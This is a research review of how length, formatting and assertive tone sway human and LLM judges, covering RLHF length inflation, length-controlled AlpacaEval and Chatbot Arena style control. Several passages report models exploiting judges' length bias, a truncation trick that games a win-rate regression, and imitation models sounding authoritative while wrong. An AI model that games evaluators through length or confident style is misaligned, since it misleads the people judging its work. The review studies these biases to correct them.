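Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. Five models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, and a fifth set of outputs had no such instruction. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 outputs for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of these outputs themselves. The table leaves out outputs in which the model refused to answer.

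| Requested tone | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, although the researchers found the most there. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

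The researchers' percentages are imprecise. They are consistent with counts of 6 errors in 48 outputs, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so the rise from cautious to assertive could be due to chance. The crowd's opposite trend comes from several times as many outputs and is harder to attribute to chance. Part of the gap between the two groups may come from how the researchers combined the crowd's answers. In the first experiment they used the most common of four verdicts, so an error that only one person noticed wasn't counted, and the second experiment had a similar setup. This could lower the crowd's figures for every tone, but it doesn't explain why they fell as the tone became more assertive.

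Outputs that people rated as more assertive tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may sound more assertive. In their first experiment, on 900 outputs, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

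Asking labelers separate questions about accuracy and quality only partly solves this problem. When the researchers showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though its facts were no worse. Their overall impression of the answer had apparently affected their factuality ratings.

### Length against accuracy

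In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) directly compared the effects of length and accuracy on preference. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some versions were correct and others contained factual or language errors, and each kind was written at about 100 words and about 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

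A crowd of 377 people compared the answers in pairs. Twenty "expert" annotators, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Multiplying an Elo difference by ln(10)/400 converts it to log-odds. Predicted win rates are in brackets below.

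| First answer against second | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 0.70 (67%) | 0.77 (68%) |
| Correct, 100 words, against major errors, 100 words | 0.38 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| Correct, 50 words, against major errors, 100 words | −0.32 (42%) | 0.79 (69%) |

Crowdworkers and experts favored the longer correct answer over the shorter one by about the same margin. This preference is reasonable, because the longer answer had room for more good advice and the instructions listed level of detail as a criterion. The groups differed in how heavily they penalized errors. For crowdworkers, doubling the length counted nearly twice as much as avoiding major errors, so they ranked the long wrong answer above the short correct one. Experts ranked the short correct answer higher.

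The experts' figures are rough, since some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons. The crowd agreed with the experts barely more often than chance would predict. Careless voting probably made the crowd's preferences look weaker than they were, but it should have weakened the effects of length and accuracy alike, so it doesn't explain why length mattered more than accuracy.

Length may also influence professionals, as it appeared to in Yang and colleagues' experiment with lawyers. But Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

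### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues changed several features of style at once by training LLaMA base models on answers from ChatGPT. 71 crowdworkers compared the trained models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

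| Feature of the output | LLaMA base model | After the most imitation training | A second answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT's first answer did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The models did not gain knowledge along with this style. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13B model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct while the imitation model's is completely wrong.

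This is good evidence that crowdworkers can miss a large difference in knowledge when two answers look alike. But style may not explain the whole improvement, because the imitation models also followed instructions far better than their base models. The fall on Natural Questions may partly reflect answer format. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13B model on short question-and-answer pairs instead, its score rose to 27.

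### When the judge is a model

Many later experiments use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than hiring people. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a length bias in these judges and a "concreteness bias", a tendency to favor citations, numbers and technical terms whether or not they are correct.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that the quality an LLM judge sees in a response depends on the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers features that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it tends to grow with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the text adds that the prompt does not already determine.

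One study used GPT-4 as the judge and compared other answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but had no more information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

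GPT-4 therefore seems to reward added content more than length alone. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) supports this view. In its test of passages containing true answers, GPT and LLaMA judges chose passages of more than 300 words over normal-length ones 40% to 55.5% of the time, which was not a significant preference. The paper's suggested explanation is that the relevant information took up only a small part of each passage. The division into two parts is still an assumption, though, because asking for more detail may also make an answer more accurate or relevant.

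These results may not carry over to people. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 rate the same answers, and its ratings imply a preference of 2.22 in log-odds for the longer correct answer, about three times the human figures. GPT-4 also rated answers with grammatical mistakes below answers with major factual errors, while the experts strongly preferred the answers with grammatical mistakes. People have limited time, so extra information can burden them. In an example from Hu and colleagues, people chose a concise answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while GPT-4 chose a much longer one.

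### How RLHF amplifies a preference for length

RLHF can turn a slight preference into a large change in the outputs. If training with a reward r and a penalty β for drifting from the supervised model worked perfectly, the new probability of each output would be proportional to

P_SFT(output) × e^(r/β).

Suppose the reward rises by a for each extra token, and the supervised model's output lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average length then changes by a × s²/β. If labelers dislike length, a is negative and the outputs become shorter. For InstructGPT, β was 0.02. With invented values of a = 0.001 and s = 30, outputs become 45 tokens longer on average, even though an answer with 100 extra tokens would win only 52.5% of comparisons against an equally good one. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the example shows that a length preference too weak to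 notice in the labels can substantially change the length of a model's outputs.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of length in 7B models trained on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers, Stack has votes on technical answers, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. To find how much of the gain in reward was unrelated to length, the researchers grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared those from before and after RLHF within each band. They also trained models with a reward based only on length.

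| Preference data | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Reward gain unrelated to length | Win rate of RLHF over SFT | Win rate of length-only training over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues found that a reward that ignored content produced nearly the same win rates as ordinary RLHF. They attribute this mainly to the reward models. The preference data favored longer outputs only slightly, but on WebGPT the correlation between reward and length was 0.72.

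The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT outputs from before and after RLHF had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the supervised model, the figure was 15%. The win rates also came from language models simulating human judges. These judges did not simply choose the longer text. Selecting the longest of eight supervised outputs gave an average of 141 tokens and a 48% win rate on WebGPT, while training for length alone gave 118 tokens and a 56% win rate. The researchers suggest that training for length also made the outputs more descriptive.

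RLHF can avoid large increases in length. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT kept outputs to 128 tokens, and simulated judges rated them about as highly as the 230-token outputs of ordinary RLHF. But every method that trained successfully produced longer outputs than the supervised model.

The effect also appears with a training algorithm other than the one used for InstructGPT. In a 2024 study, Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 preferred the versions with this training, but the gain was smaller, though still present, when it compared answers of similar length.

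### The likely direction in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues describe no control for output length in their evaluation. They report the lengths of prompts and example answers, but their results don't include the average length of the outputs that labelers compared, so it is unclear whether InstructGPT or GPT-3 wrote longer outputs.

GPT-3 probably wrote longer answers than InstructGPT, because it had no training to stop after an answer and the example answers used to train the tuned models were short. Those examples averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by labelers and 88 for customers' prompts, with medians of 18 and 39. If InstructGPT kept to similar lengths, a general preference for long answers would have lowered its ratings relative to GPT-3's, while the instruction to mark down rambling would have raised them.

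The printed samples suggest the opposite. In six of the seven that don't use labelers' prompts, InstructGPT's output is clearly longer than GPT-3's, and in the other the two are about the same length. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 wrote 30 words and InstructGPT wrote 97. But seven samples are too few to establish an average, and GPT-3 didn't attempt the task in five of them, so those outputs would probably have lost at any length.

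The direction of any length effect is easier to guess when InstructGPT is compared with the supervised baseline. That baseline learned directly from the short example answers, and RLHF lengthened outputs in all three of Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Length may therefore explain part of InstructGPT's lead over the supervised models. The choice of prompts and the few-shot prefix explain little of that lead.

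Wu and Aji's crowd workers showed a length effect of 0.70 in log-odds. An effect of that size would be less than half of InstructGPT's 1.73 lead over GPT-3 and most of its 0.90 lead over GPT-3 with the prefix. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Wu and Aji's longer answers also contained more information.

Length was also sometimes part of the task. About 26% of the reward model's training prompts contained explicit constraints other than safety rules, such as a two-paragraph limit. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed such constraints more often than GPT-3. When the customer has set a length limit, labelers may prefer a shorter answer because it better meets the request.

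#### Hedging

When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, InstructGPT's answer begins with the claim that the result can't be predicted accurately. It then discusses the cannonball's weight and the pumpkin's material before listing some likely outcomes, although the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues print the answer as an example of hedging, and they suspect that telling labelers to reward humility encouraged it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had no such instruction, gave cautious outputs the lowest quality scores. We therefore can't use their results to tell whether hedging helped or hurt InstructGPT.

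Despite its hedging, the 175B InstructGPT still gave mostly informative answers, at least on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 short-answer questions. When given a few examples in question-and-answer format, it gave true answers 71% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 69% of the time. The supervised model's figures were 52% and 27%. But an answer that lists several possible outcomes might still count as informative, so this test could miss hedging like that in the pumpkin answer.

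Tone could also have affected the error counts. If labelers overlooked more made-up information in InstructGPT's fluent answers, its advantage over GPT-3 on tasks that supplied a source text was smaller than it appeared. People can miss such errors even with the source at hand. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers found misstatements of the prompt in 2.6% of assertive outputs, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. The InstructGPT labelers had more training and closer support than the crowdworkers, so they probably missed fewer.

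### Separating style from content

A fairer test would report each output's length and its use of lists and hedging. Fact-checkers should examine the outputs first and give the judges a list of errors, so that an output's tone doesn't affect whether the judges notice its mistakes.

The researchers could also measure the effect of style by having an editor rewrite a sample of each model's outputs in a shorter, plainer form that keeps every claim. Judges would then compare the rewritten versions as well as the originals. If the tuned model's lead was smaller in the rewritten versions, the decrease would estimate how much of the lead came from presentation, for those prompts and judges. Some of that presentation could still be helpful, so people should also try using both versions for the task.

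## Adjusting a win rate for length and style

Part of a tuned model's lead may come from the length and layout of its outputs, since both influence judges. Researchers can use their existing comparisons to estimate how large that part is, by fitting a statistical model that includes style. The estimate depends on assumptions that are especially hard to defend when one of the two models is a base model.

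### The regression

The usual method adds style to the Bradley–Terry model. For an output from model A and an output from model B,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s_A − s_B + c_1 × z_1 + … + c_K × z_K.

Here p is the probability that a judge prefers A's output, and s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is A's value minus B's for one of K style features, such as length or the number of lists. Each coefficient c is the change in log-odds when the corresponding z increases by one unit.

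Researchers know the z values and the winners, and use logistic regression to estimate the strengths and coefficients. They choose the strengths and coefficients that minimize the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. Adding the same number to every strength does not change p, so they fix one model's strength in advance.

The method can separate strength from style because output lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If A wins more often on the prompts where its output is unusually long, the coefficient for length is positive. To get the adjusted win rate, researchers set every z to zero and calculate 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

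InstructGPT's 71% win rate over GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix is 0.90 in log-odds. If, to use invented figures, InstructGPT's outputs were longer by one standard deviation of the length differences, and this added 0.40 to its log-odds of winning, the adjusted log-odds would be 0.50, a win rate of about 62%. If GPT-3's outputs were longer by the same amount instead, the adjusted log-odds would be 1.30, a win rate of about 79%. Because the actual output lengths are unknown, the real adjustment could raise or lower the win rate.

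### Length control before InstructGPT

OpenAI researchers had used this method two years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with RLHF to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared the models' summaries with ones the posters had written. To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Within that range, the models learned to write longer summaries because labelers preferred them.

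They then fitted a logistic regression on which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero lowered the RLHF models' win rates over the human summaries by about 5 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size, which it beat at every summary length they examined.

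This is the closest precedent for InstructGPT's lead over the supervised baseline, which was 1.02 in log-odds. If length explained a third of that lead too, the remaining 0.68 would correspond to a win rate of about 66%. But the InstructGPT prompts covered many tasks with no common target length, so length's share could easily be different.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar correction to an automatic benchmark. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and in the version they studied, GPT-4 Turbo both judged the answers and wrote the answers that every other model had to beat. Their regression includes a term for the difficulty of each instruction, which makes the estimates more precise. Its length term is

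c × tanh(d / SD),

where d is the difference in length and SD is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off, so extra length matters less and less. It equals 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three.

The table shows how the correction changed three models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Output length relative to GPT-4 Turbo's | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
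|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier GPT-4 | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The correction erased the Snorkel model's lead of 1.05 in log-odds over the earlier GPT-4. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

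GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. After the length correction, these figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining gap may be a length effect that the correction missed, or the concise answers may have been slightly worse.

The corrected scores also ranked 38 models more similarly to human voters. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for this improvement was 0.07. The human votes were not corrected for length at the time, so the result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo valued length more than people did, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to value it.

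### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first released by LMSYS as *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four style features to the site's ranking model: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

The length measure is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. This ratio is closer than the raw token difference to how readers notice length.

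With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Scale AI later built a leaderboard on the same principle, using votes from people in the middle of ordinary conversations. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

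Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses style control in late 2026. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made one exception to using style control by default. In August 2025, it found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search. The changelog lists no later change to style control through October 2026.

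Arena has added other terms to the regression. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that start partway through a conversation with one model. It found that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and answers from the organization whose model they had been talking to, so it added a term for each bias. The second bias is relevant to any comparison whose judges already know how one model writes, as the 2022 labelers did.

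### Removing style can remove help

Li and colleagues call length a confounder, which in statistics usually means something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A customer's country would be a confounder if it affected both which model the customer received and how they voted. But tuning changes length, which in turn affects preference, so length is a mediator. Dubois and colleagues describe it as an "undesirable" one.

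Whether a preference for longer answers is undesirable depends on what the extra words contain. Suppose length has no appeal in itself, but each additional correct point adds 25 words to an answer and 0.20 to its log-odds of winning. If tuned answers contain two more correct points on average, they are 50 words longer and gain 0.40. A regression that includes length but not the number of correct points will attribute the 0.40 to the 50 extra words. Adjusting for length then lowers the win rate from 71% to 62% by removing the effect of correct points that users value.

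Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The problem also applies to features other than length. When Arena developed a control for the emotional tone of answers, it warned that a positive tone might correlate with better answers.

#### Reading the outputs behind an adjustment

Stiennon and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how much length affected ratings of news summaries. Labelers rated summaries that copied an article's first three sentences at 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the summaries published with the articles. The copied sentences averaged 475 characters and the published summaries 314. At 314 characters, the copied sentences would have scored an estimated 5.68, so by this estimate length accounted for 0.55 of the 0.69-point lead.

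They then read 20 of the 143 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them, the published summary left out one of the article's key points, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. They concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. Much of the apparent effect of length in the regression may therefore have been due to better coverage, at least in these extreme cases.

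The estimate of 5.68 also depends on which slope the researchers use. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.34 more points among the copied summaries but only 0.14 among the published ones. With the smaller slope, the copied sentences would score 6.00 at 314 characters and keep 0.46 points of their lead instead of 0.14. Length may not have a single effect when the extra words serve different purposes in the two sources.

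#### Waiting time

Scale AI's control for loading time can also remove credit for better answers. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people subconsciously associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but models that reason before answering also take longer. When the company controlled for loading time, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. Some of that drop may correct for how people respond to waiting, but some may penalize the model for reasoning that improved its answers.

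#### What each figure answers

The unadjusted win rate measures how often people prefer the tuned model's outputs as written. This is the right figure for the delivery claim, because customers receive the outputs at their actual length. The adjusted win rate estimates how often people would prefer the tuned model if both outputs had the same length and format, with the models' other differences unchanged. It is useful for the tuning claim because it helps to separate more helpful content from a change in presentation, though neither figure measures capability.

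In the invented example, reporting both 71% and 62% would be better than choosing one. If the estimated length effect accurately describes the votes, reporting only 62% assumes that the effect is all presentation, and reporting only 71% assumes that it is all help. The fair figure for the tuning claim would usually lie between them.

### When the outputs do not overlap

The adjusted win rate is most reliable when the data contain many pairs in which the two outputs are similar in length. If a tuned model's outputs are nearly always longer than the base model's, few comparisons are between outputs of equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate from the rest.

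Let m be the average length difference, measured in standard deviations of that difference. In an ordinary linear regression, adjusting to zero difference multiplies the margin of error by about √(1 + m²), and the same rule roughly holds here. The margin on InstructGPT's 0.90 was ±0.19. With m = 1, the margin after adjustment would be about ±0.27, so the adjusted win rate of 62% could be anywhere from 56% to 68%. With m = 3, the margin would be ±0.60, and if the differences were normally distributed, the tuned output would be shorter in about 1 of 740 comparisons.

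These margins assume that the trend stays linear, which it did not for the news summaries from 2020. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, where the models wrote much shorter summaries than T5, which had been fine-tuned for news. The researchers report average lengths, ratings and slopes, which are enough to project the ratings at T5's average length.

| Model | Average length in characters (standard deviation) | Average rating out of 7 | Gain per 100 characters | Projected rating at 316 characters |
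|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B RLHF model | 166 (30) | 4.86 | 1.28 | 6.78 |
| 6.7B RLHF model | 175 (30) | 5.25 | 0.87 | 6.48 |
| T5 | 316 (95) | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.92 |

The projection ranks the smallest model first, well ahead of the larger model trained in the same way. At 475 characters, both RLHF models would exceed the scale's maximum of 7. The projections are unreliable because 316 characters is almost five standard deviations above these models' average lengths. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of similar length instead of making this projection, and found that the 6.7B model nearly matched T5.

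Base and tuned models may differ as much in format as in length, as Gudibande and colleagues found with lists. Controlling for length, lists and tone together is even harder, because it requires outputs that match on all three.

#### Borrowing the coefficient from other models

Arena largely avoids the shortage of data by estimating its style coefficients from votes on hundreds of models. Some of these models write long responses and others write short ones, so there are plenty of comparisons at every length difference. But this assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever model wrote the response.

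The assumption is doubtful for a base model. An extra 100 words in a tuned model's answer are often more explanation, but in GPT-3's output they may be an invented interview that follows the answer. Researchers who applied a positive length coefficient from modern chat models to GPT-3 would treat the interview as an advantage for GPT-3 and increase InstructGPT's adjusted lead to compensate. If they estimated the coefficient from GPT-3's own comparisons, it might be negative, since labelers had instructions to mark down rambling. The adjustment would then reduce InstructGPT's lead by removing the advantage it gained from stopping when its answer was complete.

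#### Failed answers that are also short

Dubois and colleagues showed how a systematic pattern in the outputs can distort the regression's estimate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The cut answers lost and the full-length ones won, for an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. From this pattern, the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

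A base model could produce the same pattern without anyone trying to cheat. It might write a full answer when it understands the request and a stray line when it doesn't. The regression would attribute the stray lines' losses to their length. Researchers should first identify the outputs that don't attempt the task, and adjust for style only among the rest.

### Matching, length limits and rewriting

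#### Length-matched pairs

The simplest alternative is to compare only outputs of similar length. This avoids assuming a particular shape for the length effect, but it can discard most of the data. Suppose the length differences are normally distributed and the tuned outputs are longer by one standard deviation on average. Keeping only pairs that differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation would leave about 12% of them. The margin on the 71% figure is equivalent to that from roughly 490 independent comparisons. Only 59 of those would remain, and a win rate of 62% would then have a margin of about ±12 points.

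The remaining pairs may also be unusual. Two very different models are most likely to write at the same length when the prompt determines the length, as with a request for a one-line slogan. The matched win rate could then be wrong for stories even if it is accurate for slogans.

AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' version of AlpacaEval, controls for length without discarding prompts. It compares each answer from the model under test with a reference answer in the same length range. This requires several reference answers of different lengths for every instruction. A tuned model can write them on request, but a base model may ignore the request. Researchers could instead take many samples from the base model and pick the one closest in length, though that sample may not be typical of the model's output.

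A less strict approach is to average two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than its opponent's and one for prompts where it is shorter. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.98 for their regression. The method was also much easier to game. Cutting off bad answers raised the score by 40.8 points, but by only 8.5 with the regression. One of the two groups can contain so few answers that a handful of good ones determines its win rate.

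#### Length limits

Researchers can also prevent large length differences. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) capped summaries at between 128 and 384 tokens, depending on how much of the book they covered. Labelers judged how well each summary used its own length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, they imagined that each writer had a budget equal to the length of their summary. The researchers found no significant effect of length on quality and therefore did not adjust for it.

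The instruction to labelers is easy to give and works with any model, including a base model, but labelers may not fully ignore something they can plainly see. A length cap needs to be tight. The Reddit study's limit of 24 to 48 tokens still allowed one summary to be twice as long as another, and length explained about a third of the gap.

A length limit also changes the task for open-ended requests. A tuned model asked for 50 words will leave out advice it would normally give, so the test no longer measures its usual answers. Most base models can't reliably follow such a limit, and cutting their text to enforce it brings back the problems of truncation.

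#### Rewriting

Researchers can test the effect of style directly by rewriting an output to change its style while trying to keep its content, instead of inferring the effect from outputs that also differ in other ways. Formatting is the easiest feature to test because software can remove headings and bold text without changing the words. If half the judges, chosen at random, see the formatted answer and the other half see the plain one, any consistent difference in their votes comes from the formatting. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of this kind for length and formatting.

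Length is harder to change on its own. When Hu and colleagues lengthened answers by repeating them, the repetition also made the answers less consistent, so that test can't isolate the effect of length in normal, well-written answers.

Wu and Aji compared long and short answers without this repetition, but the long ones contained more advice. They also did not compare two models' answers in each other's style, which would be necessary to separate style from content when comparing base and tuned models.

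Such a test would need at least three comparisons. The figures below are invented.

| Tuned model's output | Base model's output | Tuned model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 71% |
| Rewritten in the base model's style | Original | 65% |
| Original | Rewritten in the tuned model's style | 57% |

If style and content had independent effects and the rewriting were perfect, the second and third win rates would be equal. The third might be lower because a rewriter has to add material to expand a short answer. A language model used as the rewriter may add facts that the base model never gave or correct a mistake in its answer, in which case the judges would be comparing the tuned model with the rewriter.

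Shortening has the opposite risk, since a rewriter may drop the warning that made an answer safe to follow. Changing the tone can also alter a claim. For example, changing "this usually works" to "this works" can make a correct answer incorrect.

Rewriting both outputs would make the comparison fairer, because any polish the rewriter adds would then affect both. Fact-checkers who don't know which model wrote each answer should list its claims before and after rewriting. It is better to send rewrites that change the claims back for correction, and report how many could not be fixed, than to discard those answers. Discarding them would keep the content constant but favor simple answers that are easy to rephrase.

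Rewriting a base model's output in the tuned model's style works only if the base model attempted the task. GPT-3 produced three story assignments instead of a story about a frog. They would still be assignments after a skilled editor put them into InstructGPT's style, and if the editor turned them into a story about a frog, the story would be the editor's work.

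## Checking preference against task success

A better panel of judges or a style adjustment can make a win rate more trustworthy, but the win rate still depends on the judges' impressions of the outputs. If judges can't tell that an answer is wrong, hiring more of them won't help, and a regression on their votes will reproduce the error. A separate check has to score outputs against something that doesn't depend on those impressions, such as an answer key or a crossword with one solution.

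The right check depends on the claim. To test a claim about capability, researchers need tests with known answers, run in the format that suits each model. To test a claim about the effect of tuning, they need a base and a tuned model of the same size, and tasks on which better presentation alone does not raise the score. A claim about delivery concerns customers, so the best check is to have people do a job with each system and measure how well and how quickly they finish it.

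### The 2022 benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks and also asked labelers for preferences. The table gives the benchmark scores when prompts included worked examples, the format in which base models usually do best. All scores are out of 100. The first four rows show accuracy, the next three show overlap with a reference answer, and the last shows BLEU.

| Benchmark | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 175B InstructGPT |
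|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| SST (positive or negative reviews) | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on a text) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions on a text, some unanswerable) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
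| DROP (reasoning over a paragraph) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

The 175B GPT-3 beat the 1.3B InstructGPT on all eight tests, both with and without worked examples. Some of these gaps are uncertain because the tests are short. Winograd has 104 questions, so its 15-point gap has a margin of error of about ±12 points. RTE has 277 questions, and its 7-point gap is within the margin of ±8. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, so its 23-point gap has a margin of only a point or two.

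The first two columns help explain how labelers could prefer the smaller model. Tuning the 1.3B model raised three scores and lowered five, and the changes almost exactly cancel out. Making GPT-3 larger raised every score, by about 3 to 24 points. On HellaSwag, tuning closed only 4% of the gap between the small and large base models. Tuning therefore changed which outputs labelers preferred but left the small model's overall benchmark performance about the same. This fits OpenAI's view that tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

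The 1.3B preference result is therefore not evidence of greater capability. But the preferences still matter, and the benchmarks alone don't give the true ranking, because a model that scores well on a pronoun test is no help to a customer whose request it doesn't attempt.

The benchmarks can also favor one model over the other. Worked examples give GPT-3 context that most customers' prompts lacked, and overlap scores can penalize a tuned model for its answer format, as on DROP. HellaSwag avoids the format problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to four endings, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. This is close to the task GPT-3 was trained on, but the 175B InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3, so the test does not seem to penalize tuning itself.

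The small tuned model did better than the large GPT-3 on a few measures. On two summarization benchmarks, it scored 0.214 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 0.196 for the large GPT-3. However, the paper prints identical scores on the two benchmarks for all twelve models, which is very unlikely to be right, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The TruthfulQA results depend on whether success means giving true answers or answers that are both true and informative. With one prompt that instructed models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the large GPT-3 gave true answers 57.0% of the time and the small InstructGPT 35.5%. The order reversed for answers that were both true and informative, with 22.6% for GPT-3 and 33.9% for InstructGPT, because many of GPT-3's true answers were uninformative.

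### Similar preferences, different scores

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a version of the RLHF model trained without the extra text from GPT-3's pretraining data that InstructGPT used. They report that adding this text did not reduce labelers' preference for the model.

The two models' benchmark scores differed sharply. With worked examples, the 175B version without the extra text scored 52.0 on SQuAD v2, and InstructGPT scored 69.9. On translation, they scored 26.6 and 36.8 respectively. OpenAI calls this kind of loss an "alignment tax", meaning a decline on other tasks caused by training a model on what customers ask for.

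Answer format may again explain part of the loss. On HellaSwag, the gap was smaller (75.9 against 82.0) but still larger than the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the same test. Preferences alone would have given a company little reason to choose one version over the other, even though one was clearly worse at reading and translation.

### People working with the models

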